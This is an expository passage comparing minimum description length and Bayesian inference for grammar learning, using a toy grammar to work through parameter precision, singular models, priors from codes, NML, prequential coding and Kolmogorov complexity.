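Stating precise probabilities can take more bits than it saves. In the four sentences above, the toy grammar uses the rule for B ten times, six times as Bb and four times as b. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 would shorten the data part from 10 bits to 9.7, but stating them would take about (1/2) log 10, or 1.7 bits, so the sender should keep the probabilities equal. Better probabilities would not make the universal grammar the better choice either, because they would shorten its data part by only 1.2 bits, even without counting the bits needed to state them.

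Grünwald allows any code for hypotheses as long as it does not change with the sample size. Otherwise, someone could design a new code for each n that gives short codewords to hypotheses that predict one particular sequence of n symbols with certainty. MDL would then always select the hypothesis that reproduces the data exactly, and would overfit as badly as a learner who considers only the likelihood. A grid with spacing 1/√n depends on the sample size, but the sender can avoid this problem by stating the precision in the message, using the code for whole numbers. Stating that each probability has seven binary digits takes 5 bits, once for the whole grammar.

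With few parameters, the precision used to encode them hardly affects the comparison between grammars. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) points out that in models with very many parameters, such as neural networks, the choice of precision changes the balance between the length of the model and the length of the data.

### When parameters overlap

The formula (k/2) log n assumes that every parameter has its own effect on the probabilities of sentences. Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameter values always give different probabilities and every small change in the parameters has a measurable effect (technically, the Fisher information matrix is positive definite). All other models are singular, including hidden Markov models, which pass through a series of unobserved states and emit a symbol at each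 step, and, in general, models that contain hidden variables or grammatical rules. The formula's assumption therefore fails for many of the grammars to which linguists would want to apply MDL.

An extension of the toy grammar shows how parameters can overlap. Let S become aBa as before, and let B and C be two hidden states that both produce b's:

B → bB with probability p, bC with probability q, or b
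C → bC with probability r, or b

The extended grammar has three parameters, p, q and r. Suppose that the utterances come from the original toy grammar, which stops after each b with probability 1/2. The extended grammar can reproduce its probabilities exactly in two ways. If q = 0 and p = 1/2, the grammar never reaches C, so r can have any value. If r = 1/2, C behaves just like B, so p and q can have any values that add up to 1/2. In the three-dimensional space of parameter values, the correct settings form two lines that cross, whereas a regular model would have a single point.

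A sender can exploit this. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, construct a two-part code that gives shorter codewords to distributions that occupy more of the parameter space. If a fraction V of all parameter settings comes close enough to the right distribution, the codeword takes log(1/V) bits. "Close enough" means a loss of about 1/n bits per observation, so that the loss over the whole sample stays bounded. In a regular model with k parameters, V is then proportional to n^(−k/2), and the cost is again (k/2) log n. In a singular model, V shrinks more slowly and the cost is about

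λ log n

where λ, the learning coefficient, is smaller than k/2. (A further term, proportional to log log n, can reduce the cost a little more.) For the extended toy grammar λ is 1, compared with k/2 = 1.5. With 10,000 observations this makes about 13 bits instead of 20, leaving smaller terms aside.

The mathematics behind λ predates this code. Watanabe (1999), in *Algebraic Analysis for Non-regular Learning Machines*, proved that the Bayesian counterpart of the description length grows as λ log n in such models and that λ never exceeds k/2. Yamazaki and Watanabe (2003) applied the method to hidden Markov models in *Stochastic complexities of hidden Markov models*. Urdshals and colleagues added an explicit two-part code that achieves the shorter description length, assuming the model contains the distribution that produced the data. They also tested the connection on neural language models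 from the Pythia family, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, by rounding the parameters ever more coarsely until performance had dropped by a fixed amount. Over a large part of training, the number of levels the parameters needed rose linearly with the estimated λ. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) extends the construction to programs for a universal machine that reads random bits, the setting of Solomonoff's theory.

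A learner cannot simply replace k/2 with λ, because λ depends on the unknown distribution that produced the utterances. In the extended toy grammar, λ is 1 only because C is superfluous. If the source really had two states, all three parameters would matter. Watanabe therefore proposed estimating the total from the sample. The method reduces the influence of the data by raising the likelihood to the power 1/ln n, then averages the data term over all parameter settings, weighted by their posterior probability. The result matches the correct total in its leading terms for both regular and singular models.

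Counting parameters can still lead to the right grammar, given enough data. *Asymptotic Analysis of Model Selection Criteria for General Hidden Markov Models* (2018) proves that BIC almost surely converges on the correct hidden Markov model as the sample grows, if that model is among the candidates and some technical conditions hold. An excessive penalty grows only with log n, while the loss from a grammar that fits badly grows in proportion to n. The excess matters more in small samples, where a learner who applies a penalty of (k/2) log n may reject an extra hidden symbol that would have shortened the message.

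## Why the prior 2^-|G| makes the two criteria identical

MDL picks the grammar with the smallest |G| − log p(U|G). The MAP grammar has the largest p(U|G) × p(G). If every grammar has the prior 2^-|G|, the two criteria always pick the same grammar.

### The proof

By the definition of a logarithm, |G| equals −log 2^-|G|. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying numbers, so

|G| − log p(U|G) = −log (2^-|G| × p(U|G))

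The description length |G| − log₂ p(U|G) equals −log₂(2^-|G| × p(U|G)). Since −log₂ x falls as x rises, the grammar that minimises the description length maximises the product 2^-|G| × p(U|G). When p(G) = 2^-|G|, this product is the numerator in Bayes' rule. Dividing it by p(U), which is the same for every grammar, gives the posterior and leaves the ranking of grammars unchanged.

The proof covers the whole ranking, not just the winner, and it turns differences in length into odds. If one message is d bits shorter than another, its grammar is 2^d times as probable after the utterances. Here is how the toy grammar, with its total of 46 bits for aba, abba, abbba and abbbba, compares with its rivals:

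| Rival | Total bits | Prior odds for toy grammar | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal grammar | 65.2 | 1 to 512 | 308 million to 1 | about 600,000 to 1 |
| List | 80 | 2^36 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 2^34 to 1 |
| S → Ba, B → Bb or a | 47 | 1 to 8 | 16 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

The utterances favour the list by four to one, but its prior is so low that the posterior odds are 2^34 (about 17 billion) to 1 against it. The prior is low because the list is long, and each extra symbol in a grammar takes three bits and so divides its prior by eight. In the comparison with the universal grammar, the prior favours the universal grammar because it is shorter, but the evidence from the utterances against it is strong enough to outweigh the prior.

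### Grammar lengths need a prefix code

The numbers 2^-|G| can serve as a prior only if their sum is finite. A prefix code guarantees this, since the Kraft inequality limits the sum to 1. The 3-bit code behind the table is a prefix code for grammars, because the end-of-grammar marker appears only at the end. A grammar of n symbols has n − 1 symbols drawn from the other six, followed by the marker, so there are at most 6^(n−1) such grammars, and each contributes 8^-n to the sum. Summed over all n, these contributions total at most 1/2. The true sum is smaller, because many strings of symbols are not grammars.

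If the values 2^-|G| sum to less than 1, dividing each by the sum produces a proper prior. This raises every grammar's probability by the same factor, so the odds and the ranking stay the same.

Other measures of length may not define a prior. Suppose the learner counted symbols instead of bits and gave the 12-symbol toy grammar the value 2^-12. Consider only grammars with a single rule for S and no alternatives. There are 4^m ways to fill the right side with m symbols from S, B, a and b, and each of these grammars has m + 3 symbols. Together they contribute 4^m × 2^-(m+3), or 2^m/8, which grows without limit as m increases. The learner could still choose the grammar with the smallest sum of symbol count and data bits, but no prior over all grammars would correspond to that choice.

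A uniform prior over all grammars also fails. Chen (1996), in *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language*, argues that only finitely many grammars are smaller than any given size, while infinitely many are larger, so a uniform choice would have no chance of picking one below that size. Chen connects this with overfitting, because a learner who maximises the likelihood alone behaves like a Bayesian with a uniform prior, which gives far too much weight to enormous grammars.

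A uniform prior is legitimate when the number of candidates is finite. In *A General Objective for Inductive Inference*, Wallace and Georgeff (1983) look for the automaton (a machine that moves between states and prints a letter at each move) that best explains seven short strings. They compare machines with one to seven states and treat each number of states as equally probable. Stating the number of states would therefore add the same log 7, or 2.8 bits, to every message, so they leave it out. The four-state machine gives the shortest message. If the number of states had no upper limit, treating every number as equally probable would not define a prior.

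### The data need the grammar's own code

The proof also requires the encoded length of the data to be exactly −log p(U|G). Grünwald showed that with any other code, the learner can keep choosing the wrong grammar no matter how much data it receives.

Real learners can make a similar error when they encode one derivation of each sentence instead of the sentence itself. To make the search tractable, Chen approximates p(U|G) by the probability of the most probable derivation. This estimate can be much too low when the grammar can derive a sentence in many ways.

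Suppose, for example, that the utterances really do come from the universal grammar, S → SS | a | b, with equal probabilities. A competitor is

S → aS | bS | a | b

This competing grammar also generates every string of a's and b's, but each in only one way. With correct coding, the universal grammar takes about 3.8 bits per sentence on average and the competitor takes 4, so the learner will settle on the universal grammar. If the learner instead spells out a derivation, a sentence from the universal grammar takes three choices on average, or 4.75 bits, while the competitor still takes 4. The competitor's rules are nine bits longer, but its shorter sentence encodings make up for this after about a dozen sentences, and from then on the learner is increasingly confident in the wrong grammar.

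The messages that Wallace and Georgeff define also encode how the machine produced the data. Their total length is the negative logarithm of the product of the machine's prior and the probability of that behaviour. The shortest message therefore encodes the most probable combination of a machine and a behaviour, which need not include the most probable machine. In their automaton example it does, because each machine can produce the data in at most one way.

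### The two lengths need equal weight

If the learner multiplies |G| by a weight w before adding the data term, the same proof works with the prior 2^(-w|G|). A weight of 0 gives every grammar the same prior, so the choice depends only on the likelihood. A weight of 2 squares every prior value.

Weighting |G| by w is also equivalent to changing the amount of evidence. Dividing the whole criterion by w removes the weight from |G| and multiplies the data term by 1/w, without changing the ranking. A learner with a weight of 1/2 therefore ranks grammars as if every utterance had occurred twice.

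For the four sentences, the toy grammar beats the list at any weight w above 1/18 and beats the universal grammar at any w up to about 3.1. It beats S → Ba, B → Bb | a only when w is below 4/3, because that grammar is three bits shorter but needs four more bits for the data.

The sum of 2^(-w|G|) over all grammars stays finite when the weight w is above 1, because every term is smaller than at w = 1, but it can be infinite when w is below 1. For example, counting symbols instead of bits in the 3-bit code is the same as setting w to 1/3, which makes the sum infinite.

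The choice of units can also introduce a weight. Stolcke and Omohundro's *Inducing Probabilistic Grammars by Bayesian Model Merging* gives the prior as proportional to e^(-ℓ), where ℓ is a number of bits. Taken literally, this would give ℓ a weight of 1.44, because e is about 2^1.44, and S → Ba, B → Bb | a would win. But a worked-out version of the prior in *Best-first Model Merging for Hidden Markov Model Induction* shows that the lengths are in natural logarithms, so the weight is 1.

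The proof matches each weight with a prior, but which weight generalises best is an empirical question.

### The choice of a single grammar

Both criteria select the same grammar, but that grammar need not be very probable. Changing the toy grammar's second rule to B → bB | b leaves the grammar's length and the probability of every sentence unchanged. The two grammars tie at 46 bits, so neither can have a posterior above 1/2. A Bayesian who wanted to predict the next sentence would average over all the grammars rather than rely on one.

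Picking a single grammar requires particular care when rule probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, because a code can state only rounded values. A Bayesian prior over such a continuum is a density, which assigns probability to ranges of values and practically none to any exact value. Wallace and Georgeff therefore give each rounded value the total prior probability of the range it represents.

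Maximising the density itself can produce a grammar that rules out sentences the learner has heard. Goldwater's (2007) *Nonparametric Bayesian Models of Lexical Acquisition* describes a grammar in which S becomes X, Y or B, X and Y both become a, and B becomes b. The prior density strongly favours rule probabilities near zero. After one a and one b, a standard method for finding the maximum sets the probabilities of X and Y to zero, so the grammar can no longer generate a. The density rises without limit near zero, so its negative logarithm falls without limit. Such a density does not correspond to a code, because no codeword can have a negative length.

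### Every prior defines a length

The argument also works in reverse. Take any prior over a countable set of grammars and define

|G| = −log p(G)

The values 2^-|G| are then just the prior probabilities. They add up to 1, so the Kraft inequality holds and a prefix code with these lengths exists. Minimising |G| − log p(U|G) with this code is the same as maximising p(G) × p(U|G). Any Bayesian who chooses the MAP grammar is therefore choosing the shortest two-part message in some code. (With whole-number lengths, rounding up changes the odds between two grammars by less than a factor of two, which matters only in close contests.)

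This argument does not require simple grammars to have high priors. Suppose a learner is convinced from the start that the list of four sentences is the right grammar. The learner can give the list the one-bit codeword 0 and describe every other grammar with a 1 followed by its description in the 3-bit code, which yields a valid prefix code. The list now takes 1 + 8 = 9 bits in total and the toy grammar takes 37 + 10 = 47, so MDL selects the list at odds of 2^38 to 1.

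The identity therefore does not itself favour simpler grammars. A prior can favour complex grammars only up to a point, because infinitely many of them have to share a total probability of 1. For any positive probability, however small, there is a length beyond which all grammars together receive less than that. But that length can be a million bits, and the prior can rank shorter grammars in any order.

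### How the preference for short grammars enters

The preference comes from choosing to measure |G| as the length of the written rules. Under the 3-bit code, the one-sentence grammar S → a takes 12 bits and the toy grammar takes 36, so S → a is about 17 million times as probable before the learner hears anything. This is hard to defend as a serious opinion about human languages. De Marcken says that the prior 2^-|G| heavily favours grammars that are "improbably simple from the linguistic perspective".

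Chen concludes that, mathematically, MDL "does not give us anything above the Bayesian framework". He still sees two benefits, one of which is practical. Inventing a prior over grammars is hard, but anyone who can design a notation for grammars has already specified a prior, and can combine it with more conventional ones.

Priors of this kind have the other benefit of often matching what people expect of the world. Chen imagines a coin that has come up heads a hundred times. A program that prints 101 heads is shorter than one that prints 100 heads and a tail, so if shorter programs have higher priors, another head is more probable. By the same reasoning, 97 is the probable next number after the primes from 2 to 89. The reasoning is less reliable for short sequences. The shortest program for 2, 3, 5, 7 probably just prints those four numbers, which gives no reason to expect 11. Chen does not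 trust such priors for exact probabilities either, and he replaces the general programming language with a notation designed for grammars.

A notation can imply beliefs that its designer never intended. Chen compares two codes for a small grammar:

NP → D N
D → a | the
N → boat | cat | tree

The grammar takes 272 bits when typed out as text, with eight bits per character. Chen's other code lists the words once and then refers to all symbols by number, which takes 231 bits. In the text version, renaming NP as NounPhrase would add eight characters, or 64 bits, and divide the grammar's prior by 2^64, even though the grammar would generate exactly the same sentences. Renaming placeholder symbols has no effect in the numbered code because it leaves out their names. Chen notes that the text version may be shorter for large grammars, because it can give frequent symbols short names. Chen advises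 choosing a code that gives short descriptions to the grammars one expects to meet. A prior derived from a code is no more trustworthy than any other, and it is useful only as far as it reflects how common different grammars are.

Wallace and Georgeff make the same point about description languages in general. They call a language efficient if the length of each hypothesis is roughly minus the logarithm of the probability that someone will want to state it. Adopting a language therefore means adopting a prior and limiting which hypotheses are possible. The 3-bit code has only two placeholder symbols, S and B. A grammar that needs a third has no codeword, so its prior is zero and the learner can't arrive at it, whatever the evidence.

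### Separate priors for rules and their probabilities

Stolcke and Omohundro split the prior into two factors, one for the structure of the grammar (its rules) and one for the probabilities attached to those rules. They base only the structure factor on description length. In a grammar with N placeholder symbols, each occurrence of such a symbol takes log N bits.

The rule probabilities get a Dirichlet distribution, a standard density for sets of probabilities that add up to 1. For a rule whose alternatives have probabilities θ₁ to θₘ, the version that Stolcke and Omohundro use is proportional to

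θ₁^(α−1) × θ₂^(α−1) × … × θₘ^(α−1)

If α is 1, every combination of probabilities is equally credible. A larger α favours roughly equal probabilities, and a smaller one favours probabilities near 0 or 1. Setting α above 1 is similar to adding imaginary uses of each alternative to the observed ones.

Stolcke and Omohundro then look for the structure with the highest posterior, averaging the likelihood over all possible rule probabilities instead of selecting particular values. For the toy grammar's ten choices at B in the four sentences, the average likelihood with α = 1 is 1/2310, or 11.2 bits. Stating a suitable probability and then using it to encode the choices would take about the same, 11.4 bits. The average therefore already accounts for the extra bits needed when the probabilities aren't known in advance, and nobody has to decide how precisely to write them down. Wallace and Georgeff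 had already used the same formula for automata and noted that it gives nearly the length of a message that states the probabilities.

The averaging itself favors simpler structures, even if all structures have the same prior. *Best-first Model Merging for Hidden Markov Model Induction* compares two election pundits. One gives three candidates a probability of 1/3 each, and the other gives just two of them 1/2 each. If one of those two wins, the second pundit gains credibility relative to the first by a factor of 3/2, because the first had spread probability more thinly. In the same way, a grammar with many adjustable probabilities spreads probability over many possible samples.

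Goldwater prefers to define priors entirely by equations of this sort because they make the assumptions easier to see. She objects that seemingly minor changes to an encoding can alter an MDL learner's results in ways that make no linguistic sense. An equation that gives each grammar a definite probability still corresponds to a code, with lengths −log p(G), but those lengths may differ from the lengths of the written rules.

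## Where description length and Bayesian inference differ

MDL and Bayes' rule agree when a learner uses a two-part code to pick one grammar. But a Bayesian learner doesn't have to pick one, and many MDL researchers now use codes that don't specify a hypothesis. Others measure description length by the shortest possible program, which agrees with Bayes' rule only under certain conditions.

### Prediction by averaging

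Bayes' rule yields a posterior probability for every grammar, and a learner can use all of them at once. Vitányi and Li (2008), in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, show with a coin why this can improve predictions. The coin lands heads with probability 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence so far makes 1/3 twice as credible as 2/3. The best single hypothesis is therefore 1/3. But the probability of heads on the next toss is

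2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9

which matches neither hypothesis.

The same thing happens with grammars. Suppose the only candidates are the toy grammar and S → Ba, B → Bb | a. After aba, abba, abbba and abbbba, the toy grammar is twice as probable as the other. A learner who adopts the toy grammar gives the sentence aa a probability of zero, because the toy grammar can't generate it. A learner who averages the two grammars gives aa a probability of 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6. If the next speaker says aa, the averaging learner needs 2.6 bits to encode it, while the other learner has no codeword for it.

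An MDL learner can avoid this trap without averaging by repeating its search for the best hypothesis for every possible continuation. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, call this the dynamic method, as opposed to the static method, which predicts from the currently best hypothesis alone. In the dynamic method, the learner compares the 46 bits needed for the four sentences with the best total after each possible next sentence. Adding aa would bring the total to 48 bits, two more than before, so aa scores 2^-2, or 1/4. By the same calculation, aba scores 1/2, abba 1/4, abbba 1/8 and so on. The scores add up to 1.25, and dividing by that sum gives aa a probability of 1/5, close to the 1/6 from averaging. Poland and Hutter prove that both methods converge on the true probabilities if the true distribution is among the candidates, though with much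 weaker guarantees than averaging offers.

Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013), in *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, describe an ideal learner who averages over every program that a universal computer can run. A program of l bits has weight 2^-l, the probability of producing it by choosing each bit at random. To predict how the language will continue, the learner adds up the weights of all programs whose output begins with what it has heard so far. It never settles on a grammar. It assumes only that some computable process produces the language, not that the language has a grammar or that sentences are independent. No computer can calculate these sums exactly, so a real learner has to approximate them.

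Selecting one hypothesis can be a good approximation to averaging over all of them. *One Model for the Learning of Language* (2017), which describes a learner that infers programs from strings, predicts that a few concise, well-fitting hypotheses will hold most of the posterior probability. Some problems also call for a single hypothesis even when averaging would predict better. De Marcken treats language acquisition as a problem in which the learner must end up with a single grammar. Grünwald gives the example of biologists reconstructing evolutionary trees, who need one tree because an average of several very different trees is almost impossible to interpret.

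### Many grammars for one language

A learner may care less about the grammar than about the language, that is, which sentences are possible. The most probable grammar need not generate the most probable language, because several grammars can generate the same one. Suppose that the learner has heard only aba and abba, and compares these seven grammars in the 3-bit code:

| Grammar | Generates aa? | Total bits |
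|---|---|---|
| S → Ba, B → Bb or a | yes | 38 |
| S → aB, B → bB or a | yes | 38 |
| S → aBa, B → Bb or b | no | 39 |
| S → aBa, B → bB or b | no | 39 |
| S → aB, B → bB or ba | no | 39 |
| S → Ba, B → Bb or ab | no | 39 |
| S → aBa, B → BB or b | no | 40 |

The two shortest messages belong to grammars that generate aa. But a 38-bit grammar is only twice as probable as a 39-bit one and four times as probable as a 40-bit one. If the 40-bit grammar counts as 1, the grammars with aa add up to 8 and those without it to 9. A learner who picks the best grammar will accept aa, while one who picks the more probable language will reject it. (Reordering the rules or their alternatives gives four versions of each grammar, which leaves the comparison unchanged.)

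Different grammars often assign the same probability to every string. In an example from Stolcke and Omohundro, a program simplifies a hidden Markov model in four steps, three of which leave the probability of every string unchanged. The parameter code of Urdshals and colleagues accounts for such duplicates, but the length of a written grammar does not.

Rule probabilities raise a similar problem, since changing them turns the same set of rules into a different stochastic grammar. Stolcke and Omohundro therefore compare sets of rules by their marginal likelihood, which is their average likelihood over all possible rule probabilities. This comes closer to averaging over both rules and probabilities than picking the single best combination of them does.

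This can change which rules win. With all probabilities fixed at 1/2, the toy grammar's total after four sentences was 46 bits, against 47 for its rival, S → Ba, B → Bb | a. Now suppose the probabilities are unknown, with every value equally credible beforehand. The toy grammar's ten choices at B have a marginal likelihood of 1/2310, or 11.2 bits, which brings its total to 47.2. The rival's fourteen choices, ten of Bb and four of a, have a marginal likelihood of 1/15,015, or 13.9 bits. This brings its total to 46.9, so it now wins narrowly. Under fixed probabilities, the rival gave aa a probability of 1/2. When the probabilities can vary, aa can be a less common sentence that the learner, by chance, hasn't heard yet.

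### Codes that never name a grammar

The denominator in Bayes' rule, p(U), has played no part so far because it is the same for every grammar. But it is also a probability distribution over possible samples, so it has a matching code. Its codeword for the sample has a length of

−log (the sum of p(G) × p(U|G) over all grammars)

Information theorists call this the Bayesian mixture code. It is a one-part code, since it encodes the utterances directly without first stating a grammar.

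Grünwald proves that the mixture code is never longer than the two-part code with the same prior. The two-part code uses only the largest term of the sum, and the sum is at least as large because all its terms are positive. In the table above, three other grammars are as long as the toy grammar and give each sentence the same probability as the toy grammar does. Counting the different orderings, there are 16 ways to write the same distribution. A two-part message uses log 16, or 4 bits, to choose among them, although the choice doesn't affect the utterances. The mixture code adds the probabilities of all 16 and needs at most 42 bits instead of 46.

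A two-part code also wastes codewords on messages that a sender choosing the shortest encoding would never send. It reserves a codeword for the toy grammar's description followed by any sample the grammar can generate, even if a different grammar would give that sample a shorter total encoding.

To compare codes, information theorists use regret, the number of extra bits a code needs compared with the hypothesis that fits the sample best in hindsight. Take the rule S → a | b with unknown probabilities, and samples of two utterances. If both are a, the best-fitting rule gives a probability 1, and the sample also has probability 1. If one is a and the other b, the best probabilities are 1/2 each, and the sample has probability 1/4. The four possible samples then add up to 2.5, so no code can match the best fit every time. Here are several codes that come close:

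| Code | Two the same | Two different | Sum over four samples | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-part, choosing 0, 1/2 or 1 for the probability of a | 1/3 | 1/12 | 5/6 | 1.58 bits |
| Mixture, all probabilities equally credible | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1 | 1.58 bits |
| Mixture, Jeffreys prior | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1 | 1.42 bits |
| Normalised maximum likelihood | 2/5 | 1/10 | 1 | 1.32 bits |

The Jeffreys prior gives extra weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. The normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code in the last row divides each sample's best-fit probability by the sum of these probabilities, 2.5, so every sample has the same regret, log 2.5. Yuri Shtarkov showed in 1987 that no other code has a smaller worst-case regret. Because the probabilities in a distribution can't add up to more than 1, any other distribution must give some sample a lower probability than NML does, and its regret for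 that sample is larger.

The logarithm of the total measures the complexity of the rule with adjustable probabilities. It is large when the rule can fit many different samples well. Grünwald interprets it as roughly counting how many distributions one can distinguish with a sample of that size. If a model contains M different distributions, the measure approaches log M as the sample grows. This complexity differs from the length of the written rules, because redundant symbols that don't change the probabilities of sentences add nothing to it.

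NML often fails for grammars, however, because they generate infinitely many sentences. If the toy grammar has an adjustable probability at B and the sample is a single sentence with n b's, the best fit assigns that sentence a probability of at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.72. Over all n, these probabilities add up to infinity, just as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, so NML can't divide by their total. Grünwald and Roos note that this happens with almost every standard model whose outcomes have no upper limit. They fix this by multiplying each likelihood by a weight, which they call a luckiness function, chosen to make the total finite. Unlike a prior, these weights needn't add up to 1.

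### Learning while encoding

A prequential code (short for "predictive sequential") encodes each observation with probabilities estimated from the earlier ones. The receiver has already decoded the earlier observations and can make the same estimates, so the sender doesn't need to transmit them.

Suppose the sender and receiver both know the toy grammar's rules but not the probabilities at B. They agree to count how often each alternative has occurred, add one to each count, and use the resulting proportions. The first sentence, aba, uses B → b, which has probability 1/2 because there are no observations yet. The next, abba, starts with B → Bb. With the added ones, the counts are now 1 for Bb and 2 for b, so this choice has probability 1/3. The counts are then equal, so the final B → b has probability 1/2. By the end of the fourth sentence, the product of all ten probabilities is 1/2310,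 which exactly equals the marginal likelihood computed earlier, without any averaging over the possible probabilities at B. A different way of estimating the proportions would correspond to a different prior. Grünwald and Roos point out that for most models the match between prequential and mixture codes is only approximate.

Prequential codes can be used in cases where the other codes are impractical. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that NML is intractable for deep neural networks, because it requires finding the best-fitting network for every possible data set, and uses prequential coding instead. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, describe prequential coding as a conversation between Alice and Bob, who start with identical copies of a network and the same training procedure. Alice sends the label of each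 training example, encoded with the network's current predictions, and both then train their copies on it. At the end Bob has the same trained network as Alice, which may have billions of parameters, although she has sent none of them. The number of bits she sends depends on the training procedure and the order of the examples.

A prequential code has no |G| term, so learning a complicated hypothesis adds bits through poor early predictions. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) estimates the description length of the final network as the area between the curve of its losses during training and its final loss. The corresponding figure for the toy grammar is the regret. The prequential code took 11.2 bits, and the best-fitting probabilities, 0.6 and 0.4, would have taken 9.7, so learning the probabilities added 1.5 bits.

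This difference isn't obviously the description length of anything, since every bit in the message encodes data. With a two-part code, the regret is at least the length of the hypothesis, because the rest of the message can't be shorter than the best fit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* proves a similar result for prequential codes. If a network fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on the description length of its parameters. That length is measured with a code matched to how often the training procedure produces those parameters. A network therefore counts as simple if training tends to produce it whatever the labels are, which has little to do with how long it would be if written out.

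Donoway and colleagues instead subtract the number of bits that the final network would need for the same number of new examples, and call the remainder excess description length. It is close to zero for a network trained on random labels, because those labels don't help to predict new ones. If the network memorised the labels, a two-part code would have to encode them in the network's parameters, but excess description length measures only what carries over to new data.

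### Is MDL a kind of Bayesian inference?

Grünwald rejects the common claim that MDL is just a special case of Bayesian inference. He uses the name MDL for all methods based on universal codes, which compress every sample nearly as well as the best hypothesis in hindsight. A Bayesian mixture is one of several such codes. In his account, modern Bayesians represent uncertainty with probabilities and draw all their conclusions from priors and posteriors. MDL also represents uncertainty with probabilities, although it treats them mainly as code lengths, but it does not require all conclusions to come from priors and posteriors.

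NML differs from Bayesian inference in that the probability it gives the first utterances can depend on how many the sender plans to send. In the example with S → a | b, it gave two a's in a row a probability of 2/5, or 0.4, for a planned sample of two. For a planned sample of three, the best-fit probabilities of all possible samples add up to 26/9, and the probability that the first two utterances are both a is about 0.397. For a Bayesian with a fixed prior, this probability can't depend on whether a third utterance will follow.

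Grünwald also objects to what priors mean in Bayesian inference. Researchers often use models that they know to be wrong, such as grammars that treat successive utterances as independent. A strict Bayesian who puts a prior on these grammars is certain that one of them is true, while knowing that none is. Grünwald adds that some versions of Bayesian philosophy, such as Bruno de Finetti's, avoid this problem. In MDL, the prior is a tool for getting short codes. Grünwald and Roos say that learners may give a simple hypothesis a large weight in the hope that it will soon predict well, even if they expect a more complex one to do better with more data. On this view, the prior 2^-|G| has to be justified only as a decision about which grammars to try first, not as a belief about languages.

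For two-part codes, though, the dispute is only about interpretation, since both sides choose the same grammar.

Minimum message length (MML), which grew out of Wallace's work with Boulton on classification, is Bayesian throughout. According to Grünwald, MML always uses two-part codes, designed to minimise the expected message length under the researcher's own prior beliefs. NML instead minimises the worst-case regret. The two methods still often give similar results.

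MML also solves a problem for Bayesians who choose the peak of a posterior density, which can move when they express the same parameter differently. Suppose a learner considers all values of p, the probability of B → Bb, equally credible, and then sees B → Bb once and B → b once. The posterior density of p is highest at 1/2. But the learner could just as well have described the rule by p², the probability of choosing Bb twice in a row, whose posterior density is highest at zero. That estimate would make Bb impossible although the learner has just seen it. MML avoids this because its rounded values stand for ranges, and a range has the same probability however its points are labelled.

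### Shortest programs

All the codes so far depend on someone's choice of notation. Kolmogorov complexity uses programs instead. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Using a different universal computer changes these lengths by at most a constant, though the constant can matter for small samples. No program can calculate K(x) for every x.

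Vitányi and Li define ideal MDL as the choice of the hypothesis H that minimises

K(H) + K(D|H)

where D is the data. This looks like the two-part criterion with the best possible code in both places. But the second term can behave very differently from −log Pr(D|H), where Pr(D|H) is the likelihood.

Vitányi and Li's example is a coin that lands heads n times in a row. If H is the hypothesis that the coin is fair, the sequence has probability 2^-n, so −log Pr(D|H) is n bits. A program can print "heads" n times, however, and needs only enough information to specify n. This takes about

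log n + 2 log log n

bits, plus a constant. For 1,000 heads that is about 17 bits instead of 1,000, and for a million heads about 29 bits instead of a million. The code that matches the fair coin gives every sequence of n tosses the same length, whereas the shortest program takes advantage of any pattern, including patterns that have nothing to do with H.

This makes ideal MDL a poor measure of fit. Suppose a learner hears aba a thousand times and nothing else. With the likelihood in the data term, the toy grammar takes 36 + 1,000 bits and the grammar S → aba takes 18 + 0, so the learner rightly drops the toy grammar. With K(D|H) in its place, the sample no longer counts against the toy grammar, because the data take about 17 bits under either grammar: "print aba a thousand times" is a short program whichever grammar is given.

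Hypotheses that explain nothing can score as well as any other. The total K(H) + K(D|H) can't be smaller than K(D), apart from a constant, because the two programs together produce the data. The total reaches this minimum when H is empty and the second program encodes all the data, or when H simply contains the data and the second program only copies it. These hypotheses correspond to the universal grammar and the list, which the ordinary two-part criterion rejected.

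Vitányi and Li also warn against encoding only the exceptions to a hypothesis. Someone who tried to learn English from the *Oxford English Dictionary* in this way would choose the grammar that generates every string of letters, because it is very short and has no exceptions.

### The Fundamental Inequality

Vitányi and Li work out when ideal MDL and Bayes' rule do agree. Let P be the prior. Their Fundamental Inequality states that, up to additive constants,

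K(H) + K(D|H) − α ≤ −log P(H) − log Pr(D|H) ≤ K(H) + K(D|H)

provided that the data are typical of the hypothesis and the hypothesis is typical of the prior. The middle expression is what a Bayesian minimises to find the MAP hypothesis, and the outer ones contain the total for ideal MDL. The gap α is the length of the shortest program that computes the prior plus the length of the shortest program that computes the probabilities H gives to data.

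The left half is true even without the conditions. A program can compute a distribution from its description and then decode data written in the matching code, so the shortest program is never much longer than the description plus the encoded data. The right half requires that the shortest program is not much shorter either. This holds when the data are typical of H, meaning that no program can describe them in substantially fewer bits than the code that matches H. The thousand heads are not typical of a fair coin, because they have a 17-bit description, but most sequences of tosses have no such short description. Vitányi and Li show that if one allows a saving of up to log n bits, the outcome is typical with probability greater than 1 − 1/n.

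The condition on the hypothesis works in the same way. Suppose there are 2^n hypotheses, each labelled with a different string of n bits, and all have equal prior probability, so −log P(H) = n for each. A hypothesis whose label came from n coin tosses would almost certainly be typical of this prior, but the one labelled with n zeros is not, because its description is much shorter than n bits. If the prior is 2^-K(H), then −log P(H) equals K(H) by definition, and every hypothesis is typical.

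Written grammars can easily fail this condition. A grammar that lists the sentences of the toy language with 1 to 1,000 b's takes about 1.5 million bits in the 3-bit code, but a short program could print it because the list follows an obvious pattern. The grammar is therefore very complex under the prior 2^-|G| but simple under K.

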